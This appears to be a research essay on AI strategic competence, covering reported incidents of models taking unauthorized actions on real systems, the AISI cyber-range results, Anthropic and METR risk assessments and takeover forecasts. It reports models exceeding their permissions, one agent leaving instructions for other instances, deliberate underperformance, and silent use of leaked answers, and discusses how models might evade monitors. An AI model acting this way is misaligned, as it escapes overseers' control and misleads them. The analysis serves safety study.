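The case that drew the most attention is of this second kind. On July 18, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model wrote it might have information about the case and left the name and contact fields empty. The police department flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and, judging from the transcript, thought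 the model had been making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. This was a serious failure of judgment, but it provides very little evidence about the model's ability to plan.

Several more serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Mythos 5, an internal research model and others had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later counted four incidents, including one from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed that one. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case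 of similar or greater severity.

In all four incidents, the instructions described the environment to the model as a simulation without internet access. The testers had asked for attacks, so the incidents are weak evidence of what the models would do unasked. But they do show that some of the skills models display in simulations also work on real systems, which is hard to establish any other way.

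OpenAI has also disclosed incidents, including a breach of the Australian government's Medicare portal. It notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security executive. The piece counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The executive's own tally is over 80.

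These totals are hard to turn into a measure of capability. A company that searches more transcripts finds more incidents, and nobody has published how many opportunities the models had to misbehave. The list also mixes clever workarounds with plain mistakes, as Anthropic's October report does.

The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found the model working around certain restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In those cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. The card also reports that in coding tasks where the files already contained the solution, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. So unrequested shortcuts can be very common when the model comes across them during a task, even if elaborate workarounds are rare. Neither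 requires the model to coordinate with other instances.

### A company network, and only the goal

The clearest evidence of unaided planning comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for testing attacks and defenses (a "cyber range"). The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

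Earlier ranges contained a route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, and its designers didn't know whether any route existed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models received only an objective, which was to gain control of one part of the network. They had to find a way to do it themselves.

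Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this kind of behavior in its earlier ranges. A model that had memorized a standard attack would not need to do most of these things, so recall alone is unlikely to explain the result. The models must have already known a great deal about computer security, as human experts do.

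GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate in this test is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Perfect scores, like zeros, can't rank the models that share them. Both Astra models had perfect scores, but they differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The result also shows that a score at or near zero can give little warning of later success. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. Tasks with many obstacles tend to produce such jumps. A model that gets past each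 of ten obstacles half the time finishes about one run in 1,000, which in a dozen runs looks the same as having no ability. If it gets past each one 95% of the time, it finishes about 60% of its runs.

### What the cyber range left out

Of AISI's many caveats to the result, the most important for judging strategy is that the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, looking for the intruder or responding to it. The models therefore had no opponent who could learn from their behavior and change tactics. The test did exercise their ability to revise a plan after a failure, because runs could last many hours and the models got clear signs of whether something had worked.

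The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. A configuration error gave them access to internal systems that they should have had to reach on their own, although they still had no login credentials. This helped them much as a red team does when it supplies the first steps of a plan. The models devised the rest, but the score doesn't show whether they would have managed those first steps on their own. AISI plans to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

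Several other conditions made the range easier or less realistic. The models' own safeguards against cyberattacks were off, one standard set of protections on the simulated machines didn't work with the test setup, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on. But AISI ran the tests with the internet off, which made the task harder because the models could not look anything up.

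Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

AISI thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it measured. Better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. An active defender would lower the score, perhaps to zero, but more elicitation could enable the models to overcome stronger defenses. Even with all the caveats, two models found and executed long plans in an unfamiliar system without a human-designed route.

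A model can reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk by devising and executing new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

### One long session or thousands of short ones

Models of the same generation can apparently plan their way through a company network but can't take a harmless action once in a hundred conversations. The comparison is loose because the results come from different companies' models. The two tasks are also very different, so the contrast is less strange than it looks.

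During a run on the range, the model works on one problem for hours and keeps a record of what it has tried. If an idea fails, the model usually finds out and can try another. The agents in Chen and colleagues' research experiment had much the same advantages, and they too found good methods by trying many. In the rare-action test, however, an instance that makes the wrong choice gets no error message, and it couldn't pass one on to the next instance anyway.

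GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes do not show that its instances can share a plan, because the model could take a different route in each run and no run depended on what happened in the others. In the rare-action task, the runs do depend on one another, as in the problem of the hundred sensors. Being better at solving problems within one session doesn't automatically help with that.

Model instances may not always be as isolated as testers intend. On July 28, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Most of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution.

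In one run, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to coordinate with agents in other runs of the same test and left them written instructions. The agent had evidently worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that other instances existed and would benefit from a common plan.

This improvisation is notable, but it avoids the problem that the rare-action test measures. Instances that can read one another's notes are no longer stateless, and a plan that one of them devises becomes a supplied strategy for the rest. The agent's attempt is evidence that a model may look for a communication channel when one is available. The zero in 4,000 is still the best evidence on whether instances without any channel would settle on the same plan.

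A model can improvise well while badly misjudging its situation. In another part of the same AISI test, an agent reasoned that it was probably dealing with the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, yet it apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. Its plan was resourceful but depended on this false belief. Such an error affects only one run if it stays within a single session, but if the agent had passed its plan to many other instances, they would probably all have made the same mistake.

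## How have developers used these results to judge risk?

A developer can argue that a model is safe to use because it would not attempt serious harm, or because any attempt would fail. A poor score on a strategy test supports the second argument. If a model can't work out how to act unnoticed, people will probably spot its early attempts and can restrict or retrain it before it does much harm. This reasoning only works if someone is monitoring the model, so developers have to consider the score together with the safeguards.

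### A small part of the 2025 argument

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) estimated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. Apart from the company's safeguards, the judgment rested on three claims about the model:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
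2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

The strategy test was one of three tests of related skills under the second claim. Anthropic based much of its confidence in that claim on other grounds. It had never seen Opus 4 or similar earlier models attempt anything harmful at this level of difficulty without leaving clear evidence. It also expected a model that often made mistakes on long, ordinary tasks to make them on harmful ones. In another of the three tests, Opus 4 had to complete a hidden side task. It never succeeded when a monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the task.

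On the strategy test, Opus 4 did badly in realistic conditions but was somewhat competent when situations with and without oversight were obviously different. Anthropic used only the test's standard instructions, and it had low confidence in its elicitation on all three tests.

Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, suggests why better instructions might not have helped much. In the side-task test, researchers tried several ways of getting the model to consider whether an attempt made sense before making one, but it very rarely decided against trying. Anthropic suspected that the model had too much to think about, so the model neglected this decision and focused on carrying out the attack.

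Anthropic then used the three claims in assessing nine pathways to catastrophe. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. Weak strategy is most reassuring for pathways that need difficult actions, because a few clear failures could lead the company to withdraw or modify the model, and much less reassuring when one simple action would be enough. Anthropic was least able to rule out a leak of its confidential information, which would take little sophistication.

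Anthropic also listed findings that would cast doubt on the report. One was a new method that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the three tests. This standard is lenient for a test that Opus 4 nearly always fails. If Opus 4 failed 98% of the time, a later model would have to succeed more than 51% of the time to trigger a review on this ground. The condition on general reasoning was much stricter and was set at three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were already outside the report's scope when Anthropic finished it.

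### What METR accepted and disputed

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, and "mostly" agreed with the second claim. It complained that Anthropic had not said how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply. For example, Anthropic could have said how long a task had to be before the model would be unable to complete it while hiding the evidence. METR also wanted to know which reasons for the claim mattered most. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a good score on the strategy test would have changed the conclusion.

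A more serious dispute concerned hidden motives. Anthropic thought that Opus 4 could not be deceiving its testers on a large scale, because it would have had to work out how to do so without writing down its reasoning. METR replied that a model might hide a goal with almost no deliberation, especially if training had discouraged it from writing about such goals. Anthropic had at first told METR that this training pressure was negligible, but found on further investigation that it might not have been.

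The objection is stronger for motives than for strategy. A model may not need to plan to keep quiet about a goal, but it probably would to carry out a strategy across many conversations. The strategy result could therefore be sound even if Anthropic was too confident about the model's goals.

METR also thought that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the direction of safety research. A model could do damage by steering a team towards unpromising projects, even if it carried out every experiment properly. The poor results on *TASTE* are mildly reassuring, since a model that can't tell good proposals from bad ones can't reliably choose the bad ones.

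### The test that Anthropic set aside

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer relied on the strategy test in its argument about risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), whose discussion of misalignment focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, describes the model as "clearly under-elicited" on this test and places no confidence in the result. The report does not give the score, but according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a nearly identical version of the discussion, Anthropic privately confirmed that the score was low.

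Anthropic obtained a low score both times but counted it as evidence only in 2025. The later decision was sounder, because a low score proves little when testers doubt their own elicitation.

The overall risk rating stayed at "very low but not negligible". This suggests that the strategy score had never had much effect on the rating, although other premises may have compensated for its loss. One of these was a new claim that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason without showing it and to carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic argued that the model probably could not repeatedly work out the same complex plan from scratch without people being able to detect it. The strategy test was supposed to measure a similar ability, but the evidence for Anthropic's argument was indirect and came partly from mathematics problems that the model had to solve without written reasoning.

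The evidence about long-term work came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. None thought better software and tools could make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it struggled with one part of strategic competence, revising its work in light of new information.

METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said that such a replacement was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. One of METR's two main objections was the lack of convincing evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. It asked Anthropic to make claims that a test could disprove, such as which long tasks the model could not do.

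The usual tests may also have understated what Opus 4.6 could do, since new supporting software more than doubled its performance on one programming task. METR still agreed with the overall rating, but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Able to do the work, but not unnoticed

The argument changed again in April, with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now thought the model might be able to do everything the pathways required if it had enough computing time, was not monitored, and could try again after failing. The company therefore mostly stopped relying on limits to the model's general ability, and argued instead that the model could not do these things secretly and reliably without practice.

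This narrower argument again relied partly on the model being weak at strategy. Like the other models, Mythos Preview failed the unaided versions of the rare-action test, and with help it did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the model could not take rare actions at a set rate under realistic conditions. In other tests, the model did not reliably recognize good opportunities to act. Anthropic also considered whether instances of the model might plan together on the open internet, and thought that devising ways around its safeguards there was probably beyond the model's usual strategic ability.

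Mythos Preview did worse than its less capable predecessors, so Anthropic considered whether it had held back on purpose (sandbagging). Reviewers found a more ordinary explanation in the transcripts. All the models sometimes doubted their procedure when it told them to act, but Mythos Preview returned to it less often. But in a different test, the model deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic still thought sandbagging was unlikely to have undermined its tests, but was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models.

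Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered the model the best-aligned it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but also leads clients on more dangerous climbs. People were giving Mythos Preview harder work and more independence, so its rare failures could do more damage. The risk rating rose for this reason, even though the model's worse performance on the rare-action test pointed towards lower risk.

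Anthropic also became less sure of the model's motives. In February, it treated the likely absence of dangerous goals as strong reassurance against both widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research and tampering with the training data of later models. In April, it called that reassurance moderate in both cases.

### The chance of a second attempt

The April update also makes an argument that depends directly on the model's instances being unable to coordinate. Anthropic assumed that if the model ever attempted serious harm, its instances would decide roughly independently whether to act. There would then probably be more than one attempt, which would give monitors more than one chance to catch them.

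The calculation is the same as for the hundred sensors. Suppose there are n opportunities, and the model acts on each with the probability that makes exactly one attempt most likely. The chance of either no attempts or at least two is then

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

Even at the ideal probability, the chance that the model makes either no attempt or more than one is about 56% for three opportunities and approaches 63% as the number grows. The formula in Anthropic's footnote lacks the first "1 −", but its percentages are right. Anthropic also expected the model to miss the ideal probability, which would make exactly one attempt even less likely.

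This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chance of two or more attempts is only 26%. There is a 37% chance of no attempts and a 63% chance of at least one. Of the cases with at least one attempt, 58% have exactly one (37 out of 63). A model that acts too rarely would make fewer attempts, but they would be even more likely to be isolated. Monitors therefore need to be good at catching a single attempt. Anthropic believed its own monitors were good at this for most kinds of harmful action by coding agents.

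### How other developers use strategic ability

A poor strategy score supports an inability argument, while the worst-case tests in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper support a control argument, which doesn't depend on the model being a poor strategist.

Under OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk, the ability to devise new attacks is a warning sign, so failing to devise them can help keep a model in a lower category.

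An error in measuring a model's strategic ability would therefore weaken one premise among several in Anthropic's argument, but could put the model in the wrong category under OpenAI's threshold. It would matter least for a control argument based on strong attacks devised by humans, unless the model could devise a better attack than the red team's.

### Memory, teamwork and ready-made plans

Many of these conclusions assume that each instance starts without a plan and can't easily get one from another instance. The table shows what would probably happen to four of these conclusions if that assumption stopped being true.

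| Conclusion | With persistent memory | In a team of agents | With a strategy in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances can't settle on one plan | Fails | Fails if they can communicate | Fails if they all learned the same plan |
| A model that acts once may well act again | Fails if instances can record what they did | Fails if they can communicate | Weaker if the plan covers coordination |
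| Sharing a plan leaves evidence | Holds if someone checks the memory | Holds if someone checks the messages | Does not apply, since they need not share it |
| The model has no stable dangerous goals | Probably holds | Probably holds | Doubtful if someone planted the data |

In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't secretly pass complex plans to other instances, even in sessions that used memory or subagents (instances that handle part of a larger task). The April update gives a reason for caution, because Anthropic's pre-release audit failed to detect the problem in a model it had trained to misbehave only after repeated use with the same memory file. The audit had succeeded in all three earlier exercises of this kind. Monitoring of the model's actions during use did detect the harmful behavior.

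The researchers had trained this strategy into the model, so it was supplied. The exercise shows that memory can make such a strategy hard to find in an audit, but it provides no evidence that a model would devise it on its own.

Anthropic expected that if a complex plan spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. METR accepted this argument for use inside the company but not outside it. METR also warned that people can read a message in ordinary text without understanding its effect on a model. The argument is weaker still for a short plan that only a few agents share, because there is less to notice.

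A strategy in the training data could reach every instance of a model without the instances exchanging messages. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who tampered with the data could include detailed instructions, even on how instances should coordinate. In February, Anthropic argued that weak planning would still limit the model, because it would have to adapt the instructions to circumstances they did not cover. This was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but it is less convincing for models that can revise their plans for hours, as the GPT-6 models did on AISI's cyber range. In April, Anthropic relied more on the judgment that such tampering was very unlikely.

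Each of these changes makes the score with a supplied strategy more relevant than the score without one. The two scores already differed greatly in the April results: Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed unaided but could act at close to the set rate when Anthropic supplied a procedure. A developer who relied on the unaided failures would have to reconsider the risk after giving the instances a shared memory.

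The safety argument would then depend more on the model's goals and on monitoring. METR found the February argument least convincing on goals. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested.

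## What does the gap mean for forecasts of takeover capability?

A developer's risk report covers an existing model under safeguards the developer knows, while a forecast of takeover capability concerns systems that nobody has built yet. To use the gap in such a forecast, we need to know what a takeover would require and how much of that the tests measure.

### What a takeover would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, which traces how a system could fail and which barriers might stop the failure. The Sienickis describe five properties that could let an AI system act on its own with very large consequences.

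| Component | What it covers | What mostly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performing the technical and social tasks a plan requires | The model |
| Autonomy | Choosing and taking steps without human approval | Deployment |
| Access | Tools, accounts and people through which the system can affect the world | Deployment |
| Persistence | Continuing over time, through memory, scheduled runs or long workflows | Deployment |
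| Strategic competence | Anticipating opponents, allocating resources and revising plans | The model |

They treat two other factors separately: how far the system's behavior departs from its developers' intentions, and how weak the safeguards are. Motive affects whether a system would attempt a takeover, but not whether it could succeed. Safeguards affect takeover capability because the system has to overcome human opposition, so the same system might be able to take control from an unprepared society but not from a prepared one.

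The Sienickis write the system's potential as a function of the five properties but give no formula or scale. They also warn against using these properties as a checklist, because a single error in the wrong place could do enormous damage without any planning.

A takeover is hard to achieve by accident. People would notice an attempt and respond, and a system that couldn't adapt would probably lose whatever it had gained. Strategic competence is therefore close to necessary, though a system with an overwhelming technical advantage might succeed with a poor plan.

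Since three of the five components depend mostly on deployment, takeover capability can rise while a model's test scores stay the same. A company can give a model memory, a budget and permission to work overnight without retraining it.

The tests also measure only part of strategic competence. In the rare-action test, the instances have no opponent, no resources to allocate and no feedback that would let them revise a plan. AISI's cyber range did require models to revise their plans, but nobody was defending the network.

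### Reassurance from a missing ability

The gap looks reassuring if a takeover requires strategic competence and models fail without a supplied strategy, because current models would then lack a necessary capability.

Anthropic holds a narrow version of this view. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it was somewhat reassured that no model it tested had found and carried out the rare-action strategy without substantial help, but it did not claim that this rules out a takeover.

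In April 2026, Anthropic also used its models' weakness at acting covertly in an argument about their goals:

1. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide a stable harmful goal across heavy use.
2. If one of them had been pursuing such a goal, people would therefore probably have seen warning signs.
3. They saw none, so these models probably had no such goal.
4. A similar training process will probably produce a similar result in the next model.

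The argument depends on the first step. If a model is good enough at strategy to hide a harmful goal, its good behavior is much weaker evidence about whether it has one. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

The best objection to the reassuring view is that it may soon be out of date. The lack of an ability is good evidence about what a model can do now, but a forecast for 2028 is about later models, which may have that ability. Anthropic's argument also weakens as models improve, which is when people will most want to rely on it.

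### What a hint can supply

The same test results can also be worrying. If a model fails only because it lacks an idea, it can succeed once it gets that idea from a user, the training data or another model.

The rare-action test is some evidence for this, although Anthropic does not draw that conclusion. Every model acted at least occasionally when given substantial help, but none did when given a vaguer hint. The models apparently needed specific content, but such content can be short. For example, the main rule that helped o1-mini so much in BlocksWorld fits in a sentence.

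A takeover would be a much longer contest, however, and its opponents would respond. A chess beginner who has memorized a grandmaster's first ten moves can rely on them only while the opponent makes the expected replies, and then has to work out the next moves alone. Whoever wrote a takeover plan would similarly have to anticipate how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance.

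An adviser could give a model new instructions at every turn, but then the adviser would need the strategic competence. If the adviser is a person, forecasters should count this as a person seizing power with AI's help, which would be extremely dangerous, and keep it separate from AI systems seizing control for themselves. If the adviser is a stronger model, the forecast should cover the two models together.

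The worry about hints is therefore most convincing for problems that one fixed rule solves, such as getting many instances to follow the same plan, and less convincing when the plan must adapt to an opponent.

### Systems that remember and work together

A forecaster could also decide that the gap matters little, because stateless tests make each instance work out the plan separately, and many useful systems now have memory or teammates that make this unnecessary.

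The Sienickis don't discuss the gap, but they support the main premise of this view by arguing that evaluators often need to assess the whole deployed system, including its memory, tools and permissions. Anthropic's April update shows why this matters. Its staff were using Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, sometimes without frequent human interaction. Anthropic said it could not rely on limits to the model's access alone to rule out any of the pathways to harm it considered.

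But memory provides persistence, and a team of agents that shares a notebook will persist with a bad strategy as faithfully as with a good one. The Sienickis also caution that copies of a model may coordinate unreliably and share the same weaknesses, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do. An opponent who finds one weakness may be able to use it against all of them.

This reply shows that strategic competence still matters, but it doesn't make the stateless score much more useful. The most relevant evidence for a forecast about systems with memory would come from long contests against opponents who adapt, and neither the rare-action test nor the cyber range provides such evidence.

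### How far one test should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has broad strategic competence. The model then takes a test that doesn't supply a strategy. A broadly competent model would pass only half the time, because testers may not draw out its best performance. A model without broad competence would pass 2% of the time, perhaps by recalling a method from its training data. These numbers are illustrative.

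It helps to imagine 1,000 models in this position:

- 100 are competent, of which 50 pass and 50 fail.
- 900 are not, of which 18 pass and 882 fail.

Of the 68 models that pass, 50 are competent, so a pass raises the forecaster's estimate from 10% to about 74%. Of the 932 that fail, 50 are competent, so a failure lowers it to about 5%.

A failure changes the estimate much less because the forecaster already gave it a 93% probability. It cuts the estimate roughly in half, but a model that fails still has a 1 in 19 chance of being competent, which is not negligible in a forecast of takeover capability.

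The result also depends on how good the test is. The table shows what happens to the initial 10% when the assumptions change.

| Chance that a competent model passes | Chance that another model passes | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 5.4% | 74% |
| 10% | 2% | 9.3% | 36% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.1% | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 36% |

In the second row, elicitation is so weak that a failure provides almost no evidence. Anthropic treated the strategy test for Opus 4.6 in roughly this way when it placed no confidence in a low score. In the last row, models often pass without being competent, for example because somebody has published the answer. A success is then much weaker evidence, while a failure is about as informative as before.

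Repeating the test helps only if the failures have different causes. If a model failed five independent tests like the one in the first row, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%. The model would probably fail five versions of the same test for the same reason, so the estimate should stay much closer to 5%.

The forecaster also has to consider that a system could get its strategy from somewhere else. Suppose there is an independent 30% chance of that. Before the test, the chance that the system has an adequate strategy from either source is

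1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%.

The probability is still about 34% after a failure and rises to about 81% after a success. A forecaster who takes the possibility of a supplied strategy seriously should therefore be even less reassured by a failure.

Takeover capability also depends on the other components, so none of these figures is a probability of it. Multiplying separate estimates for each component would probably give too low a probability, because the components tend to rise together. People give more autonomy and access to models that plan well.

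### Picking winners among thirty ventures

A very different test suggests that language models already had some strategic ability in 2025. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects were still collecting money, so no model could have learned the answers in training, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

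Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, using only printed summaries.

The table compares the predicted rankings with the final ones. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and random guessing would average 0.

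| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The models' lead is uncertain. With only 30 projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage over the best investor fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The managers also did well at picking the top projects, the most valuable part of the task. Their top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, close to the leading models' results and well above the best investor's 50%. In a second sample of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, the correlations were slightly lower, but most of the leading models remained near the top.

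Predicting what thousands of backers will do is part of strategic competence, and nobody gave the models a strategy for it. But the models made one-off judgments and did not have to carry out a plan, and neither backers nor rivals reacted to their predictions. Csaszar and colleagues describe studying settings in which competitors respond as an important next step.

The tournament also suggests that strategic ability is made up of several different skills. The two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, finished near the bottom of the language models. But in *TASTE*, the newer Claude Fable 5 was the best model at choosing between research proposals, although it barely beat guessing. A forecaster could conclude that models are better strategists than managers or that they have hardly any strategic ability, depending on which test they used.

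A good result in the tournament should therefore change a takeover forecast only slightly. If a broadly competent model had an 80% chance of beating the investors and a model without broad competence had a 40% chance, a win would raise the 10% estimate to about 18%. The 40% figure is high because predicting sales requires much less than winning a contest.

### What the November forecasts rest on

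In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.)

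Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this estimate comes from scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Models can often make up for poor judgment on such tests by trying many plans, so faster progress on them is weak evidence about strategy.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only an even chance of such AI before 2029. Lifland and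 colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

METR's estimate was the largest influence on the new forecast. The group also extrapolated how much AI was speeding up researchers' work, what share of research tasks it had automated, and its "research taste", or ability to choose promising research. The earlier forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used the length of coding tasks that models could complete, how much AI sped up programmers' work, and AI companies' revenue. None of these inputs measures how well a model plans against an opponent. Strategic competence is included mainly by definition, since AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks must also beat them at strategy.

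Research taste is the closest of these inputs to strategy, because it involves judging plans before trying them. When Lifland and colleagues made their main model match METR's estimate, it typically implied that AI had already reached a median researcher's taste by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with *TASTE*, where the best AI model fell well short of an experienced human. Both results may still be right, because Anthropic's internal models could be better than the one tested, and the test measured agreement with experts, which is not the same as choosing well. Still, evidence about the gap could change a forecast of AI progress here.

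Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep making AI research more efficient without much more computing power or data. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this feedback loop to continue for long. That forecast doesn't rest on evidence about strategy either. But Erdil did predict that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online game store. Many of those games require planning against opponents, so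 if the prediction came true, it would provide some evidence about strategic competence.

Kokotajlo gives current weaknesses little weight because he expects many of them to disappear quickly once AI automates AI research. In that case, poor strategy in today's models would hardly delay a takeover, provided that those models were good enough at research to build others that are better at strategy. If Erdil is right, the gap could last longer and tests of strategy would give more useful warning.

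Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, forecasts takeover capability more directly. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees about a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He expects AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, so he too treats strategic competence as a result of general progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also extrapolates from faster research and calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this extrapolation naive.

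The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would not itself be a takeover. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when AI reaches a given ability, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when a takeover visibly happens. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future that year.

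### A forecasting question that can resolve

Forecasts like these are hard to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field has few resolved forecasts from which to judge accuracy, and that forecasters often disagree partly because they define their targets differently. They recommend concrete triggers for decision-makers to reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research, neither of which measures strategy directly.

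A question about unaided strategy could read as follows:

*Will Anthropic publish a system card between January 1 and December 31, 2027, showing that a Claude model took a specified harmless action at a rate between 0.5% and 2%, when the instructions gave only the task, the action and a target rate of 1%?*

| Term | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Model | Any Claude model that is the main subject of a system card from 2027 |
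| Permitted help | The task, the action and the target rate, with no hint, procedure or tool |
| Memory | None, and no communication between conversations |
| Threshold | A rate of 0.5% to 2% over at least 4,000 separate conversations |
| Source | The system card, including any correction Anthropic publishes by the closing date |
| Closing date | December 31, 2027 |

The question resolves "yes" if at least one model meets the threshold, and "no" if Anthropic reports qualifying tests but no model meets it. If no card reports such a test, the question is void.

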